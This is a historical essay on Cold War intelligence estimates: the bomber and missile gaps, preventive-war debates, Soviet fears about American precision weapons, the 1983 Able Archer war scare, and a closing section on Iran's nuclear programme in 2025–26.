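American officials had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb, but after the test they overestimated how soon it could deliver bombs in number. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet crews could already bomb the north-western United States and return home in the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29. But Burr points out that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

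In 1948 the CIA told Truman to expect at most 50 Soviet bombs by 1955. In April 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* raised this to 200, a total the Soviets would reach between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. The military services had told the CIA's analysts that 200 bombs on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. The analysts warned that nobody had made a realistic estimate of how many Soviet bombs would reach their targets, and doubted that the Tu-4 bomber could get through an alert defence.

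The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), the strategy paper that officials gave Truman the same month, was much less cautious. It chose mid-1954, the early end of the CIA's range, as the date when the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs. It assumed that 40 to 60 per cent of them would land on target, so about 100 would hit the United States. It called the date "critical" and recommended a large military build-up to prepare for it.

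Truman approved most of the money only after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Burr argues that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support that invasion. If so, the bomb changed Soviet policy well before the Soviet air force could have used it on any scale. Forecasts of the Soviet stockpile remained very uncertain. A later CIA paper forecast about 300 bombs by mid-1955, with a range of 200 to 600.

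### The bomber gap

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. Its existing medium bombers could reach most of the United States only on one-way missions. A new four-engined jet, which Western officers called the Bison, appeared able to make the round trip.

The Soviet air force showed its Bison heavy bomber at an air display in 1955. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that ten aircraft, probably all that existed, flew past the stand more than once in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least twenty. Analysts reasoned that twenty in the air could mean forty in all, since some of any fleet is always under repair. The first three Bears, which were propeller-driven heavy bombers, appeared that July.

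The agencies then projected these numbers forward. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) estimated that Soviet units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, and would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. To reach those totals, Soviet factories would have had to deliver about 15 heavy bombers a month for three and a half years.

The analysts had little evidence that anyone in Moscow had ordered this bomber force. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would feel obliged to threaten American nuclear forces, that missiles would not be ready in time, and that the Soviet Union would therefore build bombers. They admitted they could not confidently estimate the planned size of the force. They also described the 1959 force as one the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire", so a single number served as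 both a worst case and a best estimate.

The analysts were more careful in estimating what the Soviet Union could do in 1956. They listed limits on an attack, including the small number of heavy bombers, crowded forward bases and the probable lack of in-flight refuelling. Their worst mistake was about production, an earlier stage of integration.

In July 1956 the CIA began photographing the Soviet Union from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. One of the first flights passed over the Bison bomber factory near Moscow and the airfield where new Bisons were delivered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force had claimed there were almost 100 Bisons. The photographs showed none at nine long-range bomber bases, and the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits the photographs with ending the controversy.

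The agencies were slower to lower their forecasts. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compared two of them for the White House. In 1957 the agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959, and they did not cut this to between 100 and 150 until 1958. The photographs had shown that the Soviet Union did not have the bombers yet, but they could not rule out that it intended to build them.

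The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers in all, which its leaders apparently never found satisfactory, and kept about 100 Bear bombers in long-range service. By the late 1950s it had decided to concentrate on missiles.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and launched the first artificial satellite on a similar rocket in October. The United States had not yet flown an ICBM over its full range. That December, American analysts thought the Soviet programme might be a crash effort. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, covers what came next.

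In August 1959 a panel of missile engineers and officers reviewed the evidence on the Soviet missile programme. They had expected 20 to 30 tests since their last meeting, but there had been 15. They correctly concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought it could produce as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

That winter the agencies wrote their most disputed estimate, whose conclusions appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. For the first time they made missiles on launchers their main measure, an improvement because a missile in a warehouse cannot be fired. But they had found no launch sites outside the test range. They estimated how many missiles Soviet planners would need for various purposes and checked this against what factories could make. The low end of the range matched the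 output of one plant, and the high end matched the output of two.

The table gives the launchers they forecast then and in June 1961, beside the number that analysts later established.

| | Majority, early 1960 | Air Force, early 1960 | Majority, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Air Force, June 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
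| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

The Air Force's head of intelligence argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, not just deterrence. In early 1960 the Army and Navy preferred the low end of the range, but that still meant about 140 launchers in mid-1961, 35 times the actual number. In August 1960 the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to a single estimate. Parkinson and Potter say that these footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. The low figures served those interests as well as the high ones, since the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. Nobody could settle the argument because the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was building ICBMs, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* text from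 August 1960 records.

Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimates to make the gap disappear. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told them that the forecast had also changed because there was more evidence.

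### Why there were only four

The missile in the tests, which American analysts called the SS-6, flew well but made a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities, and used a super-cold propellant that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7, whose fuel could be stored. Unaware of that decision, American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and assumed a large force would follow, though the same rocket was also launching Soviet spacecraft.

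Soviet propaganda made the mistake easier to make. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

Some evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was not building a large missile force. By studying American missile bases, CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but they could find no trace of activity on that scale. In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied, correctly, that the agencies had not looked everywhere. U-2 flights had left large parts of the country uncovered, and they ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down one of the planes.

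Bird and Bird describe the difficulty as proving a negative. One photograph can show that a missile base exists, but analysts have to see every place where a base could be before they can say there are none. The CORONA satellites made this possible. The first to return usable film, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, though in less detail.

Two other sources helped. In October 1960 an SS-7 exploded at the test range, killing many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and analysts gradually realised that a replacement for the SS-6 was coming. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States and Britain, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing but that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

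On 21 September 1961 most of the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Air Force still dissented. Some accounts give the September estimate as exactly four. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* does so, taking the figure from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former adviser on nuclear war plans. Analysts established only later that four was the actual number. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time.

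### Vulnerable bombers and the American build-up

The missile forecasts alarmed Washington mainly because they implied a threat to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force. SAC kept its bombers on a limited number of bases that the Soviet Union could easily locate. Under the CIA's August 1960 projection, the Soviet Union would be able by late 1961 to damage most of those bases in an opening salvo. Under the Air Force's projection, it would be able to do so by the middle of that year.

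Bombers that an enemy can destroy on the ground give the enemy a reason to strike first and their owner a reason to launch them early. CIA analysts already thought in 1950 that the danger of a Soviet attack would be greatest if Soviet leaders believed they could wipe out American nuclear forces by surprise, and that this danger would fall as American defences became more alert. Civil-defence planners that year assumed that the Soviet Union would aim a third of its first strike at American bombers, according to the State Department's *Policy Planning Staff Files*.

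By 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and in 1961 President Kennedy raised the share to half. SAC also began keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. These measures gave the Soviet Union less reason to strike first, however many missiles it had. But they also increased the risk of accidents. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and the continuous flights ended after the second crash.

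The United States also built far more weapons. During the bomber scare of 1956, Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget. But President Eisenhower, who knew what the U-2 had photographed, turned down later requests for extra bombers. After the Soviet launches of 1957, his administration began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and expanded the missile force after the gap proved imaginary. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

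In September 1961 the Soviet missiles were vulnerable because there were so few of them and they took so long to prepare. That month, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, studied whether a small surprise attack could destroy Soviet long-range forces on the ground. Kennedy did not adopt the plan. By bluffing about his missiles, Khrushchev had encouraged the United States to arm, but he lacked the forces to match it. Once satellites exposed the bluff, he was in a weaker position than if he had never boasted.

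Overhead photography made the competition more stable in the long run. In Fearon's arming model, a state can safely hold fewer weapons if it sees its rival's build-up early. A missile base took many months to build and satellites could photograph it repeatedly, so by the mid-1960s the United States could expect long warning of any new Soviet force.

### Why the United States did not attack first

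For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and for several more it could have done the Soviet Union far more nuclear damage than it would have suffered. Some Americans thought the country should use this advantage before losing it. In June 1946 Truman wrote in a private note that the country should build up its stock of bombs and "drop one on Stalin", though he never made this his policy.

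Public calls for preventive war were loudest in 1950. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke in favour of starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned the speech. A few days later the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic plants in a week. The Air Force removed him from his post.

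American officials considered preventive war again when both countries developed hydrogen bombs. In September 1953 Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether the cost of the arms race might one day oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. Eisenhower decided against it and explicitly rejected preventive war in his national security policy at the end of that year.

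Historians usually explain these refusals by the losses a war would have brought. The United States had sent most of its army home after 1945 and had only 13 atomic bombs in 1947. It did not know where all the Soviet atomic plants were, and it could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Other scholars put more weight on morality and argue that American leaders, and the public they would have needed to persuade, could not accept killing millions of civilians without provocation. NSC 68 gave both reasons. It said that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

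Bas and Coe propose another explanation. If American leaders believed that a Soviet bomb was very unlikely before 1951 and most likely in 1953, they had little reason to start a war in 1947 or 1948 and could reconsider when the danger was closer. The CIA would have put the chance of a Soviet bomb in 1948 at close to zero, well below the level that justified an attack in the German example. The Soviet Union then built its bomb earlier than the CIA had estimated.

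Bas and Coe point out that the expected delay also helps to explain why the United States was so unprepared. It greatly strengthened its forces in about two years after the Korean War began, and could have done so in 1946 if its leaders had thought time was short. Lack of preparation can't fully explain why the leaders did not attack, because they had chosen to be unprepared. Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot show whether the expected delay mattered more than the cost of the war.

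The years after 1949 are a harder test of Bas and Coe's explanation. They treat the shift in power as complete when the United States detected the Soviet test. But the Soviet Union had hardly any deliverable bombs for the next two years, and NSC 68 gave mid-1954 as the date when it would have enough to be dangerous. American leaders therefore had several more years in which to act and a rapidly growing arsenal, yet they still rejected preventive war. Before 1949, the belief that a Soviet bomb was far off may well have kept preventive war off the agenda. Afterwards, American leaders must have rejected it mainly because of the losses they expected from such a war and the moral objections to it.

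The analysts' mistake in expecting the first Soviet bomb in 1953 may have been fortunate. A correct forecast in 1947 would have given supporters of a preventive war two years to make their case before the Soviets had a bomb. They probably would not have persuaded Truman, since he and Eisenhower both firmly rejected the idea later.

### How much each side reacted to the other

Many accounts of the Cold War arms race say that each side built weapons in response to the other, and they often cite the missile gap as an example. According to the Bulletin, American experts rushed to build missiles to counter a Soviet lead that did not exist, and better intelligence could have delayed these weapons on both sides.

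*A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) rejects the idea of a loop in which American and Soviet build-ups drove each other. It cites a classified RAND study, completed in 1973, which found that the two countries responded to each other slowly and irregularly, in ways too varied for any general model. A Pentagon history finished in 1981 found that their responses were selective and seldom imitative, and that budgets, military organisations and national habits of thought shaped them. After the Cold War, former Soviet officials told interviewers that the main cause of their country's build-up was the arms industry's wish for steady work. Harold Brown, a defence secretary in the late 1970s, complained that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States was building or cutting its own.

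Costlow and colleagues want the United States to be free to enlarge its nuclear forces today, and they choose their evidence with that in mind. But the events of 1955–1961 support much of their argument. The Soviet Union moved to missiles instead of matching the large American bomber force. Eisenhower gave the American ICBM top priority in 1955, two years before the Soviet test. If the United States had simply been matching Soviet numbers, it would have cut its plans sharply after September 1961.

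The loop still explains part of what happened. Congress voted money for bombers after the 1955 air display, and the American missile effort accelerated after the launches of 1957. In both cases Americans were reacting to estimates of forces the Soviet Union had not built, so a historian who compared only deployed weapons would miss the connection. The estimates affected how fast and how much the United States built more than whether it built at all.

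The strategist Albert Wohlstetter further objected in 1974 that exaggerated threats could not have driven the whole arms race, because he found that American forecasters had repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy during the 1960s. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs, compared with 1,054 for the United States.

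## The Soviet Union and American precision weapons, 1978–1984

In 1980 Soviet officers could read about American weapons programmes in congressional testimony, whereas American analysts in 1960 had struggled to find out what the Soviet Union was building. The United States was trying to link airborne radar, computers and guided missiles into a network that could destroy tanks far behind the front. These devices would be of limited use until they could pass targets to one another within minutes, and Soviet officers had to judge when that would happen.

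During the same years, Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack, and historians still disagree about how close that fear came to causing a war in November 1983.

### How the network would find and strike a target

NATO expected the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to attack West Germany with successive waves of tanks. It had planned to stop the later waves with short-range nuclear weapons, but the threat to use them became less believable as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, wanted to stop those waves with conventional weapons instead. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began Assault Breaker, a programme to test whether this was possible. According to *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, its purpose was to "rip the heart" out of a Soviet attack.

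An attack would begin with an aircraft, flying at some distance from the front, using radar to pick out moving vehicles. It could do this because an echo from a moving object comes back at a slightly different frequency. The aircraft would send the vehicles' positions to a coordination centre, where computers combined them with other intelligence and officers chose a target. A missile would then fly towards the chosen tanks, while the aircraft tracked both and sent course corrections to the missile. Over the target, the missile would release small munitions, each with a sensor for finding a tank. One type would glide down and hit the tank, while another would fire a metal slug into it from about 100 metres away.

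Speed was essential because the tanks were moving. If a missile arrived 15 minutes after the radar first reported a column driving at 20 kilometres an hour, the column would have moved five kilometres. A gliding munition could search only a strip up to a kilometre wide and perhaps several kilometres long, so without a correction in flight the missile might release its whole load over an empty road.

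### What the tests showed and what reached the forces

Assault Breaker tested the idea, not a finished weapon. Two companies competed to build the radar, two to build the missile and two to build the munitions. Both missiles proved accurate enough. In the last test at White Sands, New Mexico, in late 1982, five gliding munitions each hit a different tank.

That result was less impressive than it sounds because the tanks were parked, a ground radar stood in for the airborne one, and several earlier shots had failed. The slug-firing munition hit nothing in the final tests. Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who had approved the programme, had worried from the start that a system with so many linked parts would be fragile in combat.

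By 1984 the United States had no such network in service, and in 1991 it still had only some of the parts.

| Part of the network | In 1984 | In the 1991 Gulf War | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar aircraft | Army and Air Force agree to share one type, JSTARS | Two aircraft, still in development | Full production approved in 1996 |
| Army missile | Not yet in full development | 32 fired, none with tank-hunting munitions | Longer-range versions in service |
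| Tank-hunting munitions | In development | None in service | Air-dropped type from 1994; missile type cancelled in 2003 |
| Correcting the missile from the aircraft | Tested, but not in service | Not available | Still missing in the early 2000s |

In 1991, the two JSTARS aircraft spotted about 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the Saudi town of Khafji, and pilots stopped the column. But Perry had wanted missiles to do that work. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the foundation for JSTARS, the Army missile and several other weapons. That credit is fair, but it doesn't show that the weapons worked together as the programme had proposed.

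Some of the delay came from technical problems, such as the difficulty of fitting the sensors into small munitions. Much of the rest came from the armed services. The Army would have had to rely on the Air Force to find its targets, and the Air Force would have had to fly in support of Army missiles instead of attacking the targets itself. Long-range missiles also competed for money with the new M1 tank and F-16 fighter. In 1984 the two services agreed to build different missiles. The Air Force's cruise missile nearly tripled in price, to about $2 million, and the Pentagon cancelled it. The Army accepted its own missile more readily once engineers made it fit an existing rocket launcher, because the missile then required no new kind of unit.

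### What Soviet officers saw

Soviet military writers had been discussing a new revolution in warfare since the mid-1970s, according to Barry Watts's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study for the Washington research institute CSBA. They called a network that finds targets and strikes them a *reconnaissance-strike complex*. The name emphasised the connection between the two tasks. American officers, who had separate programmes for radars, missiles and bombs, were slower to treat finding and hitting a target as a single subject.

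Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, was the best-known advocate of this view. In 1984 he wrote that new non-nuclear weapons could become at least ten times as destructive as existing ones and approach weapons of mass destruction in effect. If he was right, NATO might be able to wreck the later waves of a Soviet attack without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's large tank armies would lose much of their value.

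Ogarkov argued that the Soviet Union had to change how it fought as well as buy new weapons. He wanted new forms of operation across a whole theatre of war, and Soviet officers concluded that these would require automated command systems at every level. He knew how far behind his country was. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, because those arms depended on computers and even the defence ministry did not have enough. Computers, like electricity before them, were most useful to a military that could draw on a strong civilian industry.

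Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984. His demands for money and reform had made him enemies, though how much this contributed to his removal is uncertain. He continued to write, and American analysts still followed his work. *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, is devoted to it.

It is harder to establish how soon Soviet officers expected the American network to be ready. Their journals treated Assault Breaker and JSTARS as prime examples of a reconnaissance-strike complex, although the first was a set of tests and the second was years from its first flight with a radar. Readers of those journals could easily have thought the Americans were much further along than they were. But officers also wrote articles to win arguments at home, and those who wanted money for computers had good reason to make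 the American threat sound close.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the date?

Many American officers decided after 1991 that the Soviet writers had been right. Iraq had modelled its army on Soviet forces, and the American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of 100 hours, with very few losses. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this result to precision weapons, wide-area sensors, stealth aircraft and networked command. In 1992 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment examined whether the Soviet theorists' predictions were correct. Its director was Andrew Marshall, who had written the 1966 paper on estimating military power.

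The article on optimism also quotes Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's rule of thumb that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The article applies the law to Americans' hopes for their own weapons, but the law describes a rival's fears at least as well. The Soviet writers saw a real change coming when the Americans could not yet make the parts work together.

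The Gulf War is weaker evidence for their view than it appears. Iraq's army had long-standing weaknesses unrelated to American sensors. The coalition also fought over open desert against an opponent that did little to jam its radars. Nobody knows how well the same weapons would have done against the Soviet army in the hills and bad weather of central Germany.

Whether the Soviet writers got the date wrong depends on which date they had in mind. Anyone who expected a working network within two or three years of the 1982 tests was badly mistaken. But *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, records that American analysts at the time thought Moscow was mainly worried about the military balance five to ten years ahead. Counting from 1983, that means 1988 to 1993, a period that includes the Gulf War. This is only indirect evidence about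 precision weapons, because the analysts were describing Soviet worries about strategic forces in general.

Ogarkov also had a good reason to warn early. If the Americans needed ten years to finish their network and the Soviet Union needed fifteen to build a response, the Soviet Union had to start five years before the Americans did to be ready at the same time. Even if he expected the American network too soon, his warning could still have come too late for the Soviet Union to prepare.

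The Soviet government neither attacked nor began a successful crash programme in response to Marshal Ogarkov's warnings. Better NATO conventional weapons could make a Soviet invasion less likely to succeed, but they did not threaten the Soviet Union's survival as long as it could answer any attack with nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders were much more frightened by weapons that might take that ability away.

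### The fear of a disarming strike

Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), writes that the Soviets most feared a combination of new American weapons. Two accurate missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, might destroy most Soviet missiles before the Soviets could launch them. The Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that President Reagan announced in March 1983, would then stop the rest. The United States also planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, and Soviet officials claimed these could reach Moscow.

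Nearly all of this was still in the future. The MX entered service in 1986 and the D-5 in 1990. On the day he announced the shield, Reagan wrote in his diary that it might take twenty years or more, and the United States never built it. Warsaw Pact analysts mostly understood that these systems were years away. When the Pact's defence ministers met in 1983, they talked at length about a coming period of Western superiority, but according to Miles they did not consider that NATO might strike first.

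The memory of June 1941, when Germany surprised the Soviet Union and destroyed much of its army, made such calm harder to keep. Many senior Soviet commanders had lived through that attack, and they told their intelligence services to make sure it did not happen again.

### RYAN and its indicators

In 1981 Soviet intelligence went on alert for signs of an American surprise attack and began a collection effort called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad were to report anything a government might do just before a war. They watched for full car parks and late hours at official buildings, former presidents arriving in Washington together, blood drives, museums packing away their collections, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

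Such a list produces false alarms. The final version, which the Warsaw Pact services agreed only in 1986, had 292 indicators. Suppose each indicator has a 2 per cent chance of appearing on an ordinary day for an innocent reason, independently of the others. About six will appear on an average day, and a day with none will come about once a year. Headquarters therefore has to judge whether today's cluster is worse than usual, and it can do that only if it has recorded the indicators on many ordinary days.

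The reporting rules made this harder. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The American advisory board thought this created a cycle in which anxious leaders asked for more reports and the reports made them more anxious.

The KGB also used a computer program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength. According to the board, it was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a preemptive strike might be justified. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that it drew on more than 40,000 weighted items and that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on it. Both articles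 rely on the board, so they are not independent support. The CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), also reports that a KGB program's results indicated in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. The results of such a model look exact, but they depend on weights that people choose, and those weights could reflect an analyst's pessimism.

Miles disputes that anyone relied on RYAN in 1983. He found that the KGB housed it in a research institute and treated it as a long scientific investigation into the use of computers. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German allies that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought it a waste of time. One senior party official in Moscow pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese for Soviet missiles,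 and saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the KGB could have been running an older program that compared national strength while its new warning system was unfinished. But the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, was unlikely to start a nuclear war based on a warning system that its users distrusted.

### Able Archer, November 1983

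The autumn of 1983 was tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once.

NATO then held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staffs practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, the Warsaw Pact invaded Western Europe with chemical weapons, and NATO answered with nuclear strikes. The nuclear part ran from 7 to 11 November. To avoid alarming Moscow, the White House kept Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it.

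Some Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet aircraft flew more reconnaissance missions. Soviet forces also moved nuclear weapons out of storage, according to the board's report as cited in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. The alert began on 2 November, before the nuclear part of the exercise, according to letters that Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence official, exchanged with the researcher Nate Jones. Unredacted reprinted the exchange in *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) and in a later post.

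### Was the danger real?

American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had run intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, protested as he retired in 1989. He warned of "a potentially disastrous situation", according to the National Security Archive, a private research group. The advisory board later reopened the question. Even the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, written in reply, called the alert a worrisome episode.

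The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded in 1990 that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike, and that the United States "may have inadvertently" put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Its main criticism of the 1984 estimates was that they settled on one explanation. It argued that analysts should have set out several, and estimated how likely each was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, dismissing a real fear of attack would have been far more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for fear.

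When the report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) announced that it showed the war scare had been real. But the board had studied the Soviet Union almost entirely from a Western perspective. Miles instead searched the archives of the former Warsaw Pact countries and found little sign of alarm. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet listeners monitored the signals NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order.

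Miles traces nearly every claim of a near-war back to Gordievsky, who remembered seeing an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November. Nobody has found it in the archives. The Politburo had held an emergency session the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after the reported telegram, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise's script moved to nuclear use. Soviet officers would hardly have ended the alert then if they had feared that the exercise was cover for an attack.

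His evidence has gaps too. Most of the relevant Soviet records remain closed, and Soviet allies' archives show only what Moscow chose to share with them. Some of his witnesses are retired generals with a reason to deny that they had panicked. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill and governing from his sickbed, so Politburo minutes may not record everything that mattered.

Still, the evidence for immediate danger is thin, and there is much better evidence for a longer-lasting Soviet fear. Fischer judged, in a study the CIA published, that the Soviet alert reflected genuine fears more than propaganda, and Miles himself describes serious anxiety about growing American strength. Soviet leaders seem to have worried much more about what the United States might be able to do by the end of the decade than about what NATO would do that week.

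### What preemption would have required

A state considering preemption must weigh the losses it would suffer by striking first against those it would suffer by waiting. Let S be its loss if the enemy strikes first, F its loss if it strikes first, and q the chance that the enemy is about to attack. If no attack is coming, it loses nothing by waiting. Striking first is therefore better only if F is less than q × S, which means q must be greater than F/S.

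In a nuclear war, a country's losses if it strikes first (F) are close to its losses if it is struck first (S), because the victim can still retaliate with its surviving submarines and missiles. If a government would lose 100 by being struck first and 80 by striking first, it has to be more than 80 per cent sure of an attack before preemption makes sense. If a first strike could cut its losses to 30, it would need to be only more than 30 per cent sure. Weapons that can disarm an enemy therefore make preemption more tempting to both sides.

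RYAN could not have given Soviet leaders that much certainty. Suppose the chance of an American attack in a given week was one in 10,000, and a worrying set of indicators was 100 times as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. After seeing it, the leaders should have put the chance of attack at only about 1 per cent.

The integration lag matters to preemption mainly because it rules out an attack with weapons that are not yet ready. The Pershing missiles NATO moved during Able Archer were an older type with a range of at most 740 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, and West Germany's parliament had not yet approved the new Pershings. Soviet observers knew this. The new missiles could not be used in November 1983, though they might be a reason to fear an attack in 1985.

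Fear of what 1985 would bring is a motive for preventive war, and Andropov had described that motive in July 1981, while he was still head of the KGB. He told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they wanted superiority so that they could checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. This is the same commitment problem as in the German case. The most obvious reason the Soviet Union did not go to war over it is that nuclear retaliation was nearly certain.

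The logic behind VRYAN shows how a fear of falling behind can turn into a fear of imminent attack. A strike launched because the Soviet Union had fallen too far behind would have been preventive by the definitions used for the earlier cases, though the board called it preemptive. But the KGB also suspected that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. Anyone who believes that will treat an estimate of when a rival's weapons will be usable as an estimate of when the rival will attack, so an estimate that is several years too early can make a distant danger look imminent.

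Perroots, who saw the Soviet alert as it happened, advised against raising American forces' readiness in response. If the Americans had gone on alert, Soviet officers would have seen real military preparations alongside the rehearsed ones. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean.

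## Iran's nuclear programme and the wars of 2025 and 2026

In mid-June 2025, American officials with largely the same evidence disagreed about whether Iran was weeks or up to three years away from a nuclear weapon. Israel had begun bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that had not ended by early December.

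### From enriched uranium to a warhead

In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing the other atoms. Weapons generally use uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, had limited Iran to 3.67 per cent, but Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the first attack, according to a figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, cited in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

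Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds. If centrifuges start with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and keep all the uranium-235, they must remove about 992 atoms to reach the 90 per cent needed for weapons grade, and they have already removed 988 by the time they reach 60 per cent. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, testified in June that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one simple bomb in a week and for ten in three weeks, according to CBS News.

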